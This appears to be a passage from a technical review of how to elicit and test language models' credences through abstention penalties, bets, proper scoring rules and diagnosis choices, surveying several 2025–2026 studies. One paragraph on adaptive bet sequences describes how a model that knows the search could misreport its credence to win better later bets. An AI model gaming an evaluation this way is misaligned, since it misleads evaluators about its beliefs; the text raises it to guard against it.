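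The "no free lunch" condition excludes the additive rule, which amounts to giving t points for abstaining. With three check questions and a maximum of 80 cents, the additive rule pays about 27 cents for a right answer and 13 for a skip, so someone who gets one question wrong and skips two still earns 27 cents. On yes/no questions, random guessing earns an average of 40 cents under the additive rule and 10 cents under the multiplicative one. Frongillo and Kash treat this setting as a special case of their general theory, which allows many truthful rules unless a condition such as "no free lunch" narrows them down.

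In experiments with more than 900 worker-task pairs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, Shah and Zhou found that their rule reduced errors substantially for the same or less money. Their proof assumes that a worker's confidences on different questions are independent, which is doubtful for a language model that answers related questions from the same knowledge. Suppose two answers are either both right or both wrong, with a 0.4 chance of being right, and the threshold is 0.5. Answering both multiplies the expected reward by 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, so the model should answer despite having a credence below the threshold. The additive rule avoids this problem because each question adds separately to the expected total.

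### Penalties that did not change abstention

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether models change how often they abstain when the stated penalty for a wrong answer changes. The ten models included Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano, Llama 4 Maverick and two that reason in writing, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next-Thinking. The questions came from *Humanity's Last Exam*, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school maths). For each penalty, the researchers used all of GPQA Diamond and a fixed sample of 128 questions from each of the other two.

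The prompt set out the scoring, which was one point for a right answer, zero for "ABSTAIN" and a penalty for an error, and asked for a probability along with the answer. Penalties ranged from 0.1 to 100 points, so the minimum confidence that justified answering should have risen from 0.09 to 0.99. The prompt never gave this threshold. One language model extracted the decision, the answer and the stated probability from each reply, and another graded the answer.

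The abstention rate barely changed as the penalty changed. The models kept answering almost every question, even at penalties where abstaining would have had the higher expected score given their own stated probabilities. Those probabilities didn't change much either, which is correct, because a penalty is not evidence about the right answer.

Wang and colleagues measured how often a model made the best decision given its stated probability. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, with penalties of ten or more, the rate ranged from 12% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking to 62% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5 nano stated an average probability of about 0.51, far below the 0.91 or more needed to justify answering, yet it made the best decision only 19% of the time.

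The researchers then applied the correct threshold to the models' stated probabilities. To make scores comparable across penalties, they divided each score by one plus the penalty. GPT-5 nano's average score rose from −0.688 to −0.004, and GPT-5 mini's from −0.537 to −0.087. All ten models improved, so their stated probabilities contained information that the models had not used in their decisions. But all ten still scored below zero, the score for abstaining every time. The stated probabilities were too high for a threshold to produce a positive score on such hard questions.

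The prompt may have contributed to the result, because it also told the models to "Provide your best answer in your own words", which a model could reasonably read as an instruction to answer. Wang and colleagues tried a second prompt that kept this sentence but told the models to abstain if they weren't confident enough, and it made almost no difference. They also acknowledge that a model's stated probabilities may differ from its real credences, which might fit its decisions better. For that to explain GPT-5 nano's behaviour, the model would need credences above 0.9 in many answers that it rated at about 0.5.

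### Wording moved abstention more than stakes

Other experiments found some response to stakes. The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested on SimpleQA generally abstained more as the stated threshold rose. They still answered too often, and at penalties of three and nine points all four would have scored higher by always abstaining. Kalai and colleagues stated the threshold in their prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues left the models to derive it from the penalty, which may account for some of the difference in results.

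*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) tested models on four-option questions under payoffs that ranged from one point for a right answer and minus eight for a wrong one to eight points and minus one. If refusing scores zero, a rational model would answer only when its credence in its top option is above 0.89 under the harshest payoffs and 0.11 under the mildest. It would never refuse under the mildest, because with four options its top credence is at least 0.25. According to a summary in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), frontier models refused more as the penalty grew, but not in the way the payoffs required. They made better choices about whether to answer when they faced that decision separately from the question.

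In *I-CALM* (2026), GPT-5 mini answered questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions about both famous and obscure subjects. A right answer earned one point, an error lost one and abstaining earned 0.4, which put the threshold at 0.7. About 42% of the model's answers were wrong. Raising the penalty to 100 points moved the threshold to 0.994, but the share of wrong answers stayed at about 42%. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 points cut that share to 28.5%. Abstaining then earned more than a right answer, yet the model still answered some questions.

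Moon ran the most detailed follow-up in November 2026, on twelve versions of open models with three to eight billion parameters. The prompts stated the threshold and the reward for abstaining in the wording that Kalai and colleagues had used. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same change lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although under the stated payoffs a higher threshold should have raised it.

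A model can take the threshold into account and still abstain at the same high rate at every threshold. If its credence in its best answer is 0.3, it should abstain at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. With the extra line, the decisions were largely consistent with credences below 0.5 on almost every question. Without it, some decisions were inconsistent with any fixed credence. In the worst case, on 40% of questions, a model declined at one threshold and then answered at a stricter one.

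To test whether models don't know the odds or don't use them, Moon showed twelve models their own answers to 50 questions, told them the probability that each answer was right, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the rule perfectly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.037. Some partly relied on their own view of the answer instead of the probability supplied, so ignoring the threshold may not fully explain the low score. Among eight other open models with up to 32 billion parameters, Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31. When these two had to judge their own answers, with the added line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only about three points.

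Training helped only in part. Moon trained one model to abstain correctly at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at the more lenient threshold of 0.3, which it hadn't seen in training. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but a request to keep replies to a few words increased the share it answered at a threshold of 0.75 from 5% to 93%.

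### What an abstention implies if the threshold doesn't move

Suppose an evaluator announces a penalty of nine points and a model answers A. If the model follows the payoffs, its credence in A is at least 0.9. If it would answer regardless of the penalty, the evaluator can conclude only that its credence in A is at least 1/K, as in a forced choice among K options. With three options and all distributions of credence equally likely beforehand, the evaluator's best estimate of the model's credence in A is 0.93 in the first case and 0.61 in the second.

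Abstentions are just as easy to misread. Under a one-point penalty, an abstention should mean that no option has a credence above 0.5, but a model with a credence of 0.8 in one option might still abstain because the prompt mentions abstaining. Varying the penalty doesn't solve this. A model that answers at a penalty of three points and abstains at nine should have a credence between 0.75 and 0.9 in its answer, but only if the penalty caused the change.

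A model's threshold for answering can be useful even if it doesn't change with the announced one, as long as it is the same for every question. The model then answers the questions on which it has more confidence, even if the evaluator doesn't know how much more. With the added line in the prompt, Moon's models answered 7% to 9% of questions and got 81% to 84% of those right. When the prompt forced them to answer everything, their accuracy was between 35% and 61%. The abstentions therefore separated more reliable answers from less reliable ones, although the announced threshold had almost no effect. To turn that ranking into credences, an evaluator needs to know the level of confidence at which the model switches from abstaining to answering. Accuracy near that point would show this only if the model is well calibrated.

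An evaluator can also decide which answers to accept by asking the model for a probability and applying the threshold afterwards, as Wang and colleagues did. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was true, adjusted the resulting option probability to match known outcomes, and accepted the answer only if the adjusted probability exceeded t. This accepted 46% of answers at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. The adjustment didn't always carry over to new questions. After calibration on trivia questions from TriviaQA, the method accepted 29% of answers on PopQA at a threshold of 0.75 and scored worse than abstaining every time. An outside threshold guarantees that fewer answers pass as t rises, but which answers pass depends on the adjusted probability and doesn't show when the model itself would have declined to answer.

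## Bets and thresholds: a credence from many yes/no choices

An answer given under a penalty shows at most that the model's credence is above one threshold. By offering several bets on the same event, an evaluator can close in on the credence from both sides. Suppose a bet gains r points if the event happens and loses one point if it doesn't, and declining it gains nothing. A model with a credence of p in the event expects to gain

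pr − (1 − p) = p(r + 1) − 1

by accepting. This is positive only if p is greater than 1/(r + 1). A bet that gains nineteen points is worth accepting at any credence above 5%, and a bet that gains two points at any credence above one third. For a threshold above one half, the gain has to be smaller than the loss. A bet that gains a quarter of a point has a threshold of 80%.

If a model accepts a bet that gains four points or loses one, but declines a bet that gains two or loses one, its credence is between 20% and 33.3%. This assumes that its credence stays the same between bets and that it maximises its expected points. A cautious model might instead maximise the expected logarithm of its total. If it has two points, the bet that gains two would either double its total or halve it, so the model should accept only if its credence is above 50%, not 33.3%.

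### Fixed and adaptive questions

An evaluator who chooses n thresholds in advance divides the range from 0 to 1 into n + 1 intervals. The replies could form 2ⁿ patterns, but a model with a steady credence accepts every bet whose threshold is below that credence and declines the rest, so it can produce only n + 1 of them.

The evaluator can learn much more by choosing each threshold based on the previous replies. The search starts at 50%, moves to 75% after an acceptance or 25% after a refusal, and continues in the same way. Each reply halves the remaining interval, so n replies can distinguish up to 2ⁿ intervals. With seven bets, a fixed list gives eight intervals, each 12.5 percentage points wide, while the adaptive search gives 128, each less than one point wide.

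Adaptive questions can reward dishonesty if the model knows how the search works and every bet counts. Suppose a model with a credence of 0.6 honestly accepts the opening bet, which gains or loses one point. Its expected gain is 0.2 points, and it then declines the next bet, which has a threshold of 75%. If it instead declines the opening bet, the next one has a threshold of 25% and gains three points or loses one. Accepting that bet has an expected gain of 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 = 1.4 points, but leads the evaluator to wrongly place the model's credence between 25% and 50%. Asking each question in a fresh session prevents this, because the model can't tell how its reply will affect later bets.

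A fixed list also lets the evaluator check for consistency. If a model accepts a bet with a threshold of 20% but declines one with a threshold of 10%, no single credence explains both replies. An adaptive search cannot expose such contradictions, because every sequence of replies leads to some interval. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports how often models' decisions switched only once as the threshold rose. GPT-5.5 always passed this test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed in every case with up to three features and in 95.5% of cases with five. In the cases that passed, the switch points of these two models and Gemini 3.5 Flash were closer to the stated probabilities than those of Llama 4 and Qwen 3.6.

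Noise does more damage to a simple adaptive search than to a fixed list of thresholds. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 but wrongly declines the first bet. Even if its other six replies are right, the search ends between 49.2% and 50%. If each reply has a 5% chance of being wrong, about 30% of seven-question searches contain at least one error. On a fixed list of seven evenly spaced thresholds, an error at 50% produces one refusal in the middle of six acceptances, so the evaluator can see that something went wrong. An error would go unnoticed only next to the switch point, where it would shift the estimate by one interval.

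An adaptive search can recover from errors if it never rules out any interval completely. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) studies a method that keeps a probability for every interval and always asks about the median. If 10% of replies are wrong and all credences start equally likely, an acceptance at 50% gives the upper half a probability of 0.9 and the lower half 0.1. The next question is at 72%, rather than the 75% an ordinary binary search would use. Each reply carries at most 0.53 bits, so distinguishing 128 intervals takes about thirteen replies instead of the seven needed without errors, and more if the evaluator wants to be nearly certain. If 40% of replies are wrong, it takes about 240.

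In practice the error rate usually depends on the threshold. A model with a credence of 0.30 may reliably decline a bet with a threshold of 80%, but decline one with a threshold of 31% only slightly more than half the time. Gretta and Price compare this to finding the dose of a poison that kills half of a population, where the results are also least clear near the right answer. They therefore look only for a threshold where the replies are evenly split to within a set tolerance. Halving that tolerance roughly quadruples the number of questions needed.

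Repeating a question helps only with errors that vary between repetitions. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked GPT-OSS-120B for probabilities about stock returns and found that 95% of its answers were identical in all five passes. Averaging the passes therefore did little to remove inconsistencies between its answers about related events.

Andrews and Sarkar measured those inconsistencies by treating stated probabilities as the prices of bets. One model gave two non-overlapping ranges of returns probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, but gave the combined range 0.8167 instead of 0.7833. Someone who bought a third of a unit of each separate bet and sold a third of a unit of the combined one would gain about 0.011 whatever happened. The test relies on Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a guaranteed profit exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent. Across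 fifteen models, the average guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Finding a narrow interval for each event separately does not show that the credences are coherent.

### Proper scoring rules as mixtures of bets

Asking for a probability can replace a whole list of bets. We can rescale the bet with threshold t, without changing the threshold, so that it gains 1 − t points if the event happens and loses t points if it doesn't. For a model with credence p, accepting has an expected gain of p − t and declining gains nothing, so the best expected gain is the larger of p − t and zero. This is zero for p up to t and then rises with a slope of one.

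Suppose the model reports a probability q, and a program uses it to accept every bet with a threshold below q and decline the others. An honest report leads to the best decision on every bet, so it also maximizes the expected value of any weighted total of the payoffs. That total is therefore a proper scoring rule. Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that, apart from a few degenerate cases, every proper scoring rule for a yes/no event can be built this way. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces an earlier form of the result to 1966.

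Each bet adds one crease to the best-score function, G, at the bet's threshold. Infinitely many tiny creases can add up to a smooth convex curve, and the weight w(t) at each threshold is the curve's second derivative there. Any straight-line part left over is a bonus that depends only on the truth, so it doesn't affect the best report.

The same weights give the penalty for a report q. If the event happens, the model loses 1 − t on every bet it should have accepted but didn't, and if it doesn't happen, the model loses t on every bet it accepted:

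penalty if the event happens = ∫ from q to 1 of (1 − t)w(t) dt,

penalty if it doesn't = ∫ from 0 to q of t w(t) dt.

*A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) shows that with a constant weight of 2, these are (1 − q)² and q², the Brier score. With w(t) = 1/[t(1 − t)], they are −ln q and −ln(1 − q), the logarithmic score that developers use in the first stage of training language models.

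Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, interprets the weight at t as the chance of facing a decision with that threshold, multiplied by the stakes. The Brier score suits someone who expects to be offered a $2 ticket on the event at a price drawn evenly from $0 to $2. The logarithmic score puts more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1. Under the Brier score, reporting 0.0001 when your credence is 0.01 adds about the same expected penalty as reporting 0.51 when it is 0.50. Under the logarithmic score, the first error adds about 180 times as much as the second. Levinstein argues that the difference between 0.01 and 0.0001 matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to insure a house against fire, though probabilities eventually become too small to affect any decision.

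A fixed list of bets gives a scoring rule that puts weight only on the listed thresholds. The rule is proper but not strictly proper, because two reports between the same neighbouring thresholds always score the same. An evaluator can avoid this by drawing the threshold at random, while still asking each model at most one question per case.

*Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to score models whose option probabilities are hidden. Some companies let users add a constant to the logit of a chosen token. Suppose the model must answer "A" for yes or "B" for no, and the user adds −ln[t/(1 − t)] to the logit of "A". If the software always picks the likelier letter, the model answers "A" exactly when its original option probability for yes is at least t. The penalty is 2(1 − t) if the truth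 is yes and the model answers "B", 2t if the truth is no and it answers "A", and zero otherwise.

Suppose the option probability is 0.7 and the truth is yes. A threshold drawn evenly from 0 to 1 exceeds 0.7 in 30% of draws, and the average charge in those draws is 0.3, so the average over all draws is 0.09, the Brier score for 0.7. Plaud and colleagues show that the random thresholds add a variance of at most one third per question, so with 1,000 questions they contribute a standard error of at most 0.018. The logarithmic score can be much noisier if the model makes confident mistakes.

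This method gives an accurate average score without determining the probability on any single question. It also works for a model that ignores stakes, because the software applies the threshold. But it measures option probabilities, which may not be the credences that guide the model's decisions.

### One number behind sixteen responses

Experiments on older models suggested that stated confidence and bets often conflict. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) gave seven models $100 to bet at market prices. A bettor who maximises expected wealth should stake everything or nothing, so the stake reveals only whether the bettor's credence p is above or below the price m. A bettor who maximises the expected logarithm of wealth should stake a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of the capital on "yes", which reveals p itself. If the market gives heads on a fair coin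 a probability of 0.25, the first bettor should stake $100 and the second about $33. GPT-4o and both Gemini 2.5 models got such bets exactly right.

On real forecasting questions, however, at most 79% of any model's bets were on the side that its measured confidence favoured, and the GPT models bet on the other side more often than not. Seeing the market price doesn't explain this, because a model that moved partway towards the market's probability would still bet on the same side. The models also chose similar sides whichever goal the prompt set, so the bets followed some pattern that the stated and token-based measures of confidence missed. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025), a smaller pilot, found that stakes in a fictional currency at least provided a signal of confidence that yes/no forecasts lacked.

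Smolin and Wilder approached the problem from the other direction. Instead of choosing one response as the true measure of belief, Smolin and Wilder asked whether a single hidden number could predict all of them. They used 500 cases from each of three settings:

- In kidney-disease screening, a model read a short medical and demographic profile of a patient from a US health survey, and the event was that the patient had chronic kidney disease.
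- In Werewolf, a party game in which players try to identify hidden enemies, the model read a transcript from the viewpoint of one innocent player. The event was that another named player was a werewolf.
- In social-science forecasting, the model read the materials of a survey experiment, and the event was that the average response would be higher in condition A than in condition B.

The researchers collected sixteen responses to each case. Three were reports of likelihood: a numerical probability, a choice among five probability ranges, and a choice on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other thirteen were yes/no decisions. One was a decision with no stated payoffs, for example whether to vote to eliminate the player if this were the final vote. The other twelve covered four probability thresholds, each presented in three ways. For the 20% threshold, the researchers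 told the model in one prompt to act if the probability was at least 20%, stated in another that a missed case was four times as bad as a false alarm, and offered in a third a bet that would gain four points or lose one. In every prompt, they asked the model to give its reasoning before its answer.

The nine models were three versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. Smolin and Wilder fitted the following model separately for each of them in each setting. Every case has a latent belief z between 0 and 1. The stated probability follows a beta distribution, a flexible distribution on the range from 0 to 1:

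stated probability ~ Beta(zφ, (1 − z)φ).

Its average is z, and a larger φ means that the stated probabilities stay closer to z. For yes/no decision j, the chance of choosing yes is given by

ln[P(yes) / P(no)] = α(j) + β(j) ln[z / (1 − z)],

where β(j) is positive. This is a noisy choice rule in which a higher belief always makes yes more likely. The two responses are equally likely when ln[z/(1 − z)] equals −α(j)/β(j), so these two numbers determine the decision's threshold, and β(j) sets how sharply the model switches. With a threshold of 0.2 and β(j) = 4, for example, the chance of yes is about 4% at a belief of 0.1, 50% at 0.2 and 90% at 0.3. The two five-way questions have a similar rule with four switch points each.

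The sixteen responses must be independent of one another once z is fixed, so they can be related only through z. This requirement and the rule that yes becomes more likely as z rises are both based on *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), which tests stated probabilities without assuming any payoff.

Smolin and Wilder estimated the parameters on one set of cases. On new cases, they inferred z from the three reports and predicted the thirteen decisions, or inferred it from the decisions and predicted the reports. They scored the predictions with the concordance index, which extends the AUC to responses with more than two possible values and equals 0.5 for guessing.

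The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variance in their responses. Less capable models scored much lower, and their chance of choosing yes rose only weakly with the latent belief. Giving each case two hidden numbers, or allowing more flexible curves, didn't noticeably improve the predictions. This is evidence against the idea that betting and reporting draw on two separate beliefs, at least in these settings.

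A harder test was to predict responses to a kind of prompt that the fitted model had never seen. For this, the researchers replaced the separate parameters with two that all the decisions shared:

ln[P(yes) / P(no)] = α + β(ln[z / (1 − z)] − ln[τ(j) / (1 − τ(j))]),

where τ(j) is the threshold that the prompt implies. They could then fit the curve on two of the three presentations and predict the third, or fit it on two settings and predict the third, or do both at once. For the best models the AUC stayed close to 1, and the predictions still accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variance. For weaker models the predictions became much less accurate, so an observer would have to learn each model's habits again for each kind of prompt.

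One stated probability was nearly as informative as all the other responses together. Smolin and Wilder measured how far each improved on a concordance index of 0.5, and for the best models the stated probability alone achieved over 90% of the full set's improvement. If the full set reached 0.90 and the stated probability reached 0.87, for instance, the share would be 0.37/0.40, or about 93%. The assumption that stated probabilities average out at z can't explain this result, because the concordance index depends only on how the predictions rank the cases. An evaluator of a strong model can therefore often ask for one number instead of fifteen other responses, though that number may work less well in settings where nobody has checked it against decisions.

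### Equivalent questions, different thresholds

The estimated thresholds show whether a model treats equivalent prompts alike. GPT-5.6 Terra's were close to the thresholds the prompts implied, however the prompts presented them. Qwen3 32B's were further off, and Gemma 3 4B's further still. Weaker models often needed a higher credence to accept a bet than to make the same decision under a stated threshold. Smolin and Wilder point out that this could be risk aversion. A reluctance to recommend bets on a patient's illness would have the same effect.

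A model with such a bias can still have a steady credence. Suppose it accepts a two-point bet only when its credence is above 50%, although the payoffs imply a threshold of 33.3%. As with abstentions, an evaluator who assumes the 33.3% threshold will misinterpret the model's refusals. The evaluator can correct the threshold after seeing enough of its decisions.

In small models the credence itself may also change. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, each with at most 12 billion parameters, on cases from twenty public datasets on subjects such as medicine, finance and education. The models first gave a probability from the evidence alone. In a new session, they saw the same evidence with payoffs and gave both a probability and a decision. The thresholds ran from 9% to 91%, and the eight ways of describing the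 payoffs included bets, trades and insurance.

When the models answered without written reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability stated in the same reply. Adding payoffs also changed the stated probabilities for the same evidence by 0.16 to 0.24 more than sampling noise would explain. With step-by-step reasoning, the contradictions dropped to between 5% and 8% in three of the models but remained common in the other three. If payoffs shift the credence, replies to different bets set limits on different credences, so an evaluator can't combine them into one interval.

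Training can reduce both problems. Yamin and colleagues trained the models to repeat their own earlier probability and to choose the action it implied. The models' decisions became much more consistent, even on subjects that weren't in the training data. Consistency improved less on unfamiliar kinds of payoff. When the researchers left every description of one general type of payoff out of training, models trained to answer directly still contradicted themselves on 16% to 43% of decisions involving that type.

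### Bets that stop at one third

The bets in Smolin and Wilder's study gained 19, 9, 4 or 2 points, so their thresholds were 5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3%. A consistent model accepts all four bets whether its credence is 0.35 or 0.99. The two other presentations use the same thresholds, so they show whether framing matters, but the twelve decisions with stated payoffs still can't distinguish between credences above one third.

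The settings differ in how much this matters. Only 18% of the patients in the test data had kidney disease, so many credences should be low. In the other two settings the event was much more common, so more credences should lie above one third.

| Setting | Share of test cases in which the event was true | Highest stated threshold for a decision | Dividing lines between the five ranges of probability |
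|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney-disease screening | 18% | 33.3% | 5.07%, 7.49%, 13.02%, 29.72% |
| Werewolf | 48% | 33.3% | 10%, 20%, 33.3%, 50% |
| Social-science forecasting | 40% | 33.3% | 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% |

In Werewolf and forecasting, the question with five ranges extends further than the bets. It doesn't in kidney-disease screening, where its top range starts at 29.72%. The decision without stated payoffs may add another division. For example, someone choosing which of two experimental conditions to test again would naturally switch near 50%. But the evaluator doesn't know that threshold in advance and has to estimate it from the other responses.

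Patients with credences of 0.4 and 0.9 therefore differ mainly in the numerical report and the five-point scale. Noise could help separate them, since a very erratic model might accept a two-point bet more often at 0.9 than at 0.4, but the strongest models switch too sharply for this to help much. The study gives good evidence that these models' decisions follow a latent belief at low credences, but it hardly tests whether they would distinguish 60% from 90% when a decision depended on the difference.

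The numerical report also sets the scale of the latent belief. Without it, the decisions could show which cases the model considers more likely, but not how likely, because a belief of 0.2 could be relabelled as 0.3 if the curves changed to match. The payoffs could fix the scale only if the evaluator assumed the model follows them, which is part of what the study set out to test.

Suppose a model bets exactly as its credences require but overstates them, writing 50% when its credence is 33.3%. Its estimated threshold for the two-point bet will be about 50%, so it will look too cautious even though its decisions are correct. This distortion would affect all three presentations equally, so it could explain why all of a weaker model's thresholds are too high or too low, but not why they differ between a bet and an equivalent instruction. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the estimated thresholds closely match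 the implied ones, which suggests that its stated credences and its decisions use the same scale, at least up to one third.

The gap would be easy to close by also offering bets against the event. A bet that gains two points if the event doesn't happen and loses one if it does is worth accepting only if the model's credence in the event is below 66.7%. The other three gains would give thresholds of 80%, 90% and 95%.

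### Beliefs that depend on the reasoning text

The prompts in the main study asked for reasoning first, so each of the sixteen responses could follow a different line of argument. Smolin and Wilder examined this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 on 30 cases from each setting. They asked each model to reason about how likely the event was, without requiring a number, and sampled five reasoning texts per case. From each text they sampled five stated probabilities, which gave 750 answers for each model in each setting.

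Answers that followed the same text tended to agree more closely than answers that followed different texts. On average, the choice of text accounted for about half the variance in a model's stated probabilities for a given case. For example, if those probabilities had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the averages for different texts would have a standard deviation of about 7 points, and so would the answers after any one text.

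These figures are shares of the variance, so they don't show how large it is. GPT-OSS-120B gave nearly identical answers about stock returns, which suggests that the total variance can be very small for some models and questions. The prompt also matters, because if the reasoning texts had ended with a number, later answers would probably have copied it.

In a further experiment, the researchers sampled twenty reasoning texts per case and collected all sixteen responses after each one. They then used reports to predict decisions and decisions to predict reports, pairing responses that followed either the same text or different texts about the same case. Predictions across different texts were fairly accurate, which suggests that much of a model's belief stays the same between separate sessions. Predictions within the same text were usually more accurate, sometimes much more.

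An evaluator who wants a credence from several bets therefore has to decide whether that credence belongs to a single session or to the model across sessions. Suppose a model's reasoning leads to a credence of 0.08 in one session and 0.25 in another. It should decline a nine-point bet in the first session and accept a four-point bet in the second. Each decision is correct within its session, but together they look irrational because the model has turned down the better bet and taken the worse one.

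To measure the belief in one session, the evaluator can save the reasoning text and add each bet to a separate copy, so that all the replies start from the same argument and no copy contains the other bets. The result can help predict what the model will do next in that conversation. To predict how the model will respond to a new user with the same question, the evaluator should sample many reasoning texts and look at the whole spread of beliefs. An average of 0.25 could come from sessions that all end near 0.25, or from equal numbers that end near 0.05 and 0.45. Nearly every session should accept a bet with a threshold of 20% in the first case, but only about half should in the second.

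## Medical diagnosis when the payoffs are unknown

Unlike a bet, a request for a diagnosis usually doesn't specify what the answerer stands to gain or lose, so an evaluator has to guess how much worse the model considers a missed disease than a false alarm. A model may diagnose a disease because it considers the disease likely, or because it considers it unlikely but too dangerous to miss. The evaluator can't tell which explanation is right from the model's choices alone, however many choices they collect.

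### One set of choices, many credences

Suppose a model can diagnose a disease, rule it out or defer the decision, and its credence that the patient is sick is 0.2. A second model's credence is 0.5. The second model's payoffs are 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times the first model's when the patient is sick, and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times the first model's when the patient is healthy.

| Response | First model: payoff if sick | First model: payoff if healthy | Second model: payoff if sick | Second model: payoff if healthy | Expected payoff for both |
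|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose | 10 | −5 | 4 | −8 | −2 |
| Rule out | −20 | 5 | −8 | 8 | 0 |
| Defer | −1 | −1 | −0.4 | −1.6 | −1 |

Both models rule the disease out, although one considers it more than twice as likely as the other does. Any two credences p and q that give every state some probability can lead to the same choices in this way. If one model has credence p and payoffs u, a model with credence q and payoffs (p/q)u in each state has the same expected payoffs, because q × (p/q)u = pu. This holds for any response the evaluator might add, so offering more bets on the same patient doesn't help distinguish the two credences. Economists call this the identification problem, and *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) states it for any finite number of states.

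If a model's payoffs are the same for every patient, testing many patients may show an evaluator which patients the model considers more at risk, but not how great it thinks the risk is. Suppose the second model always gives four times the odds of disease that the first model gives, and keeps the payoffs in the table. When the first model's credences are 5%, 20% and 50%, the second's are about 17%, 50% and 80%. The two models still have the same best response for every patient.

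### Constant payoffs and proxy events

The classical remedy is to assume that a prize is worth the same whichever state is true. In the table, the first model loses one point by deferring in either state, while the second loses 0.4 points if the patient is sick and 1.6 if the patient is healthy. If deferring means paying a fee that is equally bad in both states, only the first description is acceptable and the credence must be 0.2. Savage's theorem yields a unique credence only under the assumption that prizes are worth the same in every state.

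Tsakas gives an example in which it is hard to believe that money is worth the same in every outcome. A man is paralysed by a neurological disease, and his wife may value money more if he recovers and they can spend it together. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases, her credence in his recovery is 0.9. If it is worth nine times as much when he recovers, her credence is only 0.5. Savage conceded in a letter to the economist Robert Aumann that the problem was serious, but was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". When a language model bets on a patient's illness, its choices may likewise depend on more than its credence and the points at stake.

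Some theorists reply that the problem is harmless, because an observer who assumes constant payoffs will still predict the agent's choices correctly. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, answers that people often want to know an agent's belief for reasons other than predicting its choices. An investor who asks a property expert about future prices wants to use the expert's credence in her own decision, and doesn't care whether the expert is about to buy a house. Doctors who consult a language model likewise want to use its credence in their own decisions.

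Tsakas's solution is to ask about a second event, called a proxy, in which the agent has no stake once the original state is known. Suppose the husband enters a drug trial in which he has a 50% chance of getting a placebo, and nobody tells his wife which treatment he got. Once she knows whether he recovered, she has no reason to care which treatment it was. The evaluator can therefore offer her some bets on the placebo that count only if he recovers, and others that count only if he stays paralysed. Within each set, a dollar is worth the same to her whichever treatment he got, so her choices reveal her credences.

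Say that her credence that he took the placebo is 0.25 if he recovers and 0.5625 if he doesn't. These must average out at the known chance of 0.5. If r is her overall credence in his recovery, then

0.25r + 0.5625(1 − r) = 0.5,

which gives r = 0.2. By Bayes' rule, her credence in his recovery if he took the placebo is 0.25 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.1. The placebo has no effect, so this is also her credence in his recovery without any trial.

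Real drug trials are not always available, but other proxies are easier to arrange. In another of Tsakas's examples, a doctor predicts that the husband will recover, and the wife learns that the doctor has a 50% chance of being a charlatan whose predictions are pure noise. An evaluator could adapt this for a language model by describing a test result that may have come from a broken machine and offering bets on whether the machine was broken. The model would still have to prefer more points to fewer and update its credences by Bayes' rule, though Tsakas suggests that further data could correct for other ways of updating. The method also fails if the proxy and the original state are independent. Older proposals rely on hypothetical choices, very large stakes or agents who can influence the outcome, and none has become standard.

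Researchers with access to a network's activations can look for the belief there instead. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, start from the same difficulty, that an agent may make a bad move because it has a wrong belief, has a different goal or fails to act on a correct belief. They tested GPT-OSS-20B on a grid where it had to fetch a key and unlock a door. They used probes to estimate its beliefs about its position, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. After the model had reasoned, its moves fitted the estimated beliefs better, with the average value lost by not choosing the best move falling from 0.47 to 0.27. But the estimates were rough. After reasoning, the probes identified the right cell only 13% of the time in new states, and the inferred values predicted 45% of new moves, from four options. Errors in either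 estimate could look like a gap between belief and action.

### Testing a stated probability against a diagnosis

In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (2026), later retitled *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues asked a model for the probability that a patient had a disease and, in a separate session, for a diagnosis. The separate sessions prevented the model from adjusting its diagnosis to fit a number it had just written. It is hard to give a language model a credible incentive, so the researchers did not try to set the payoffs themselves. Instead, they tested whether the stated probability could be the credence behind the diagnosis under any payoffs at all.

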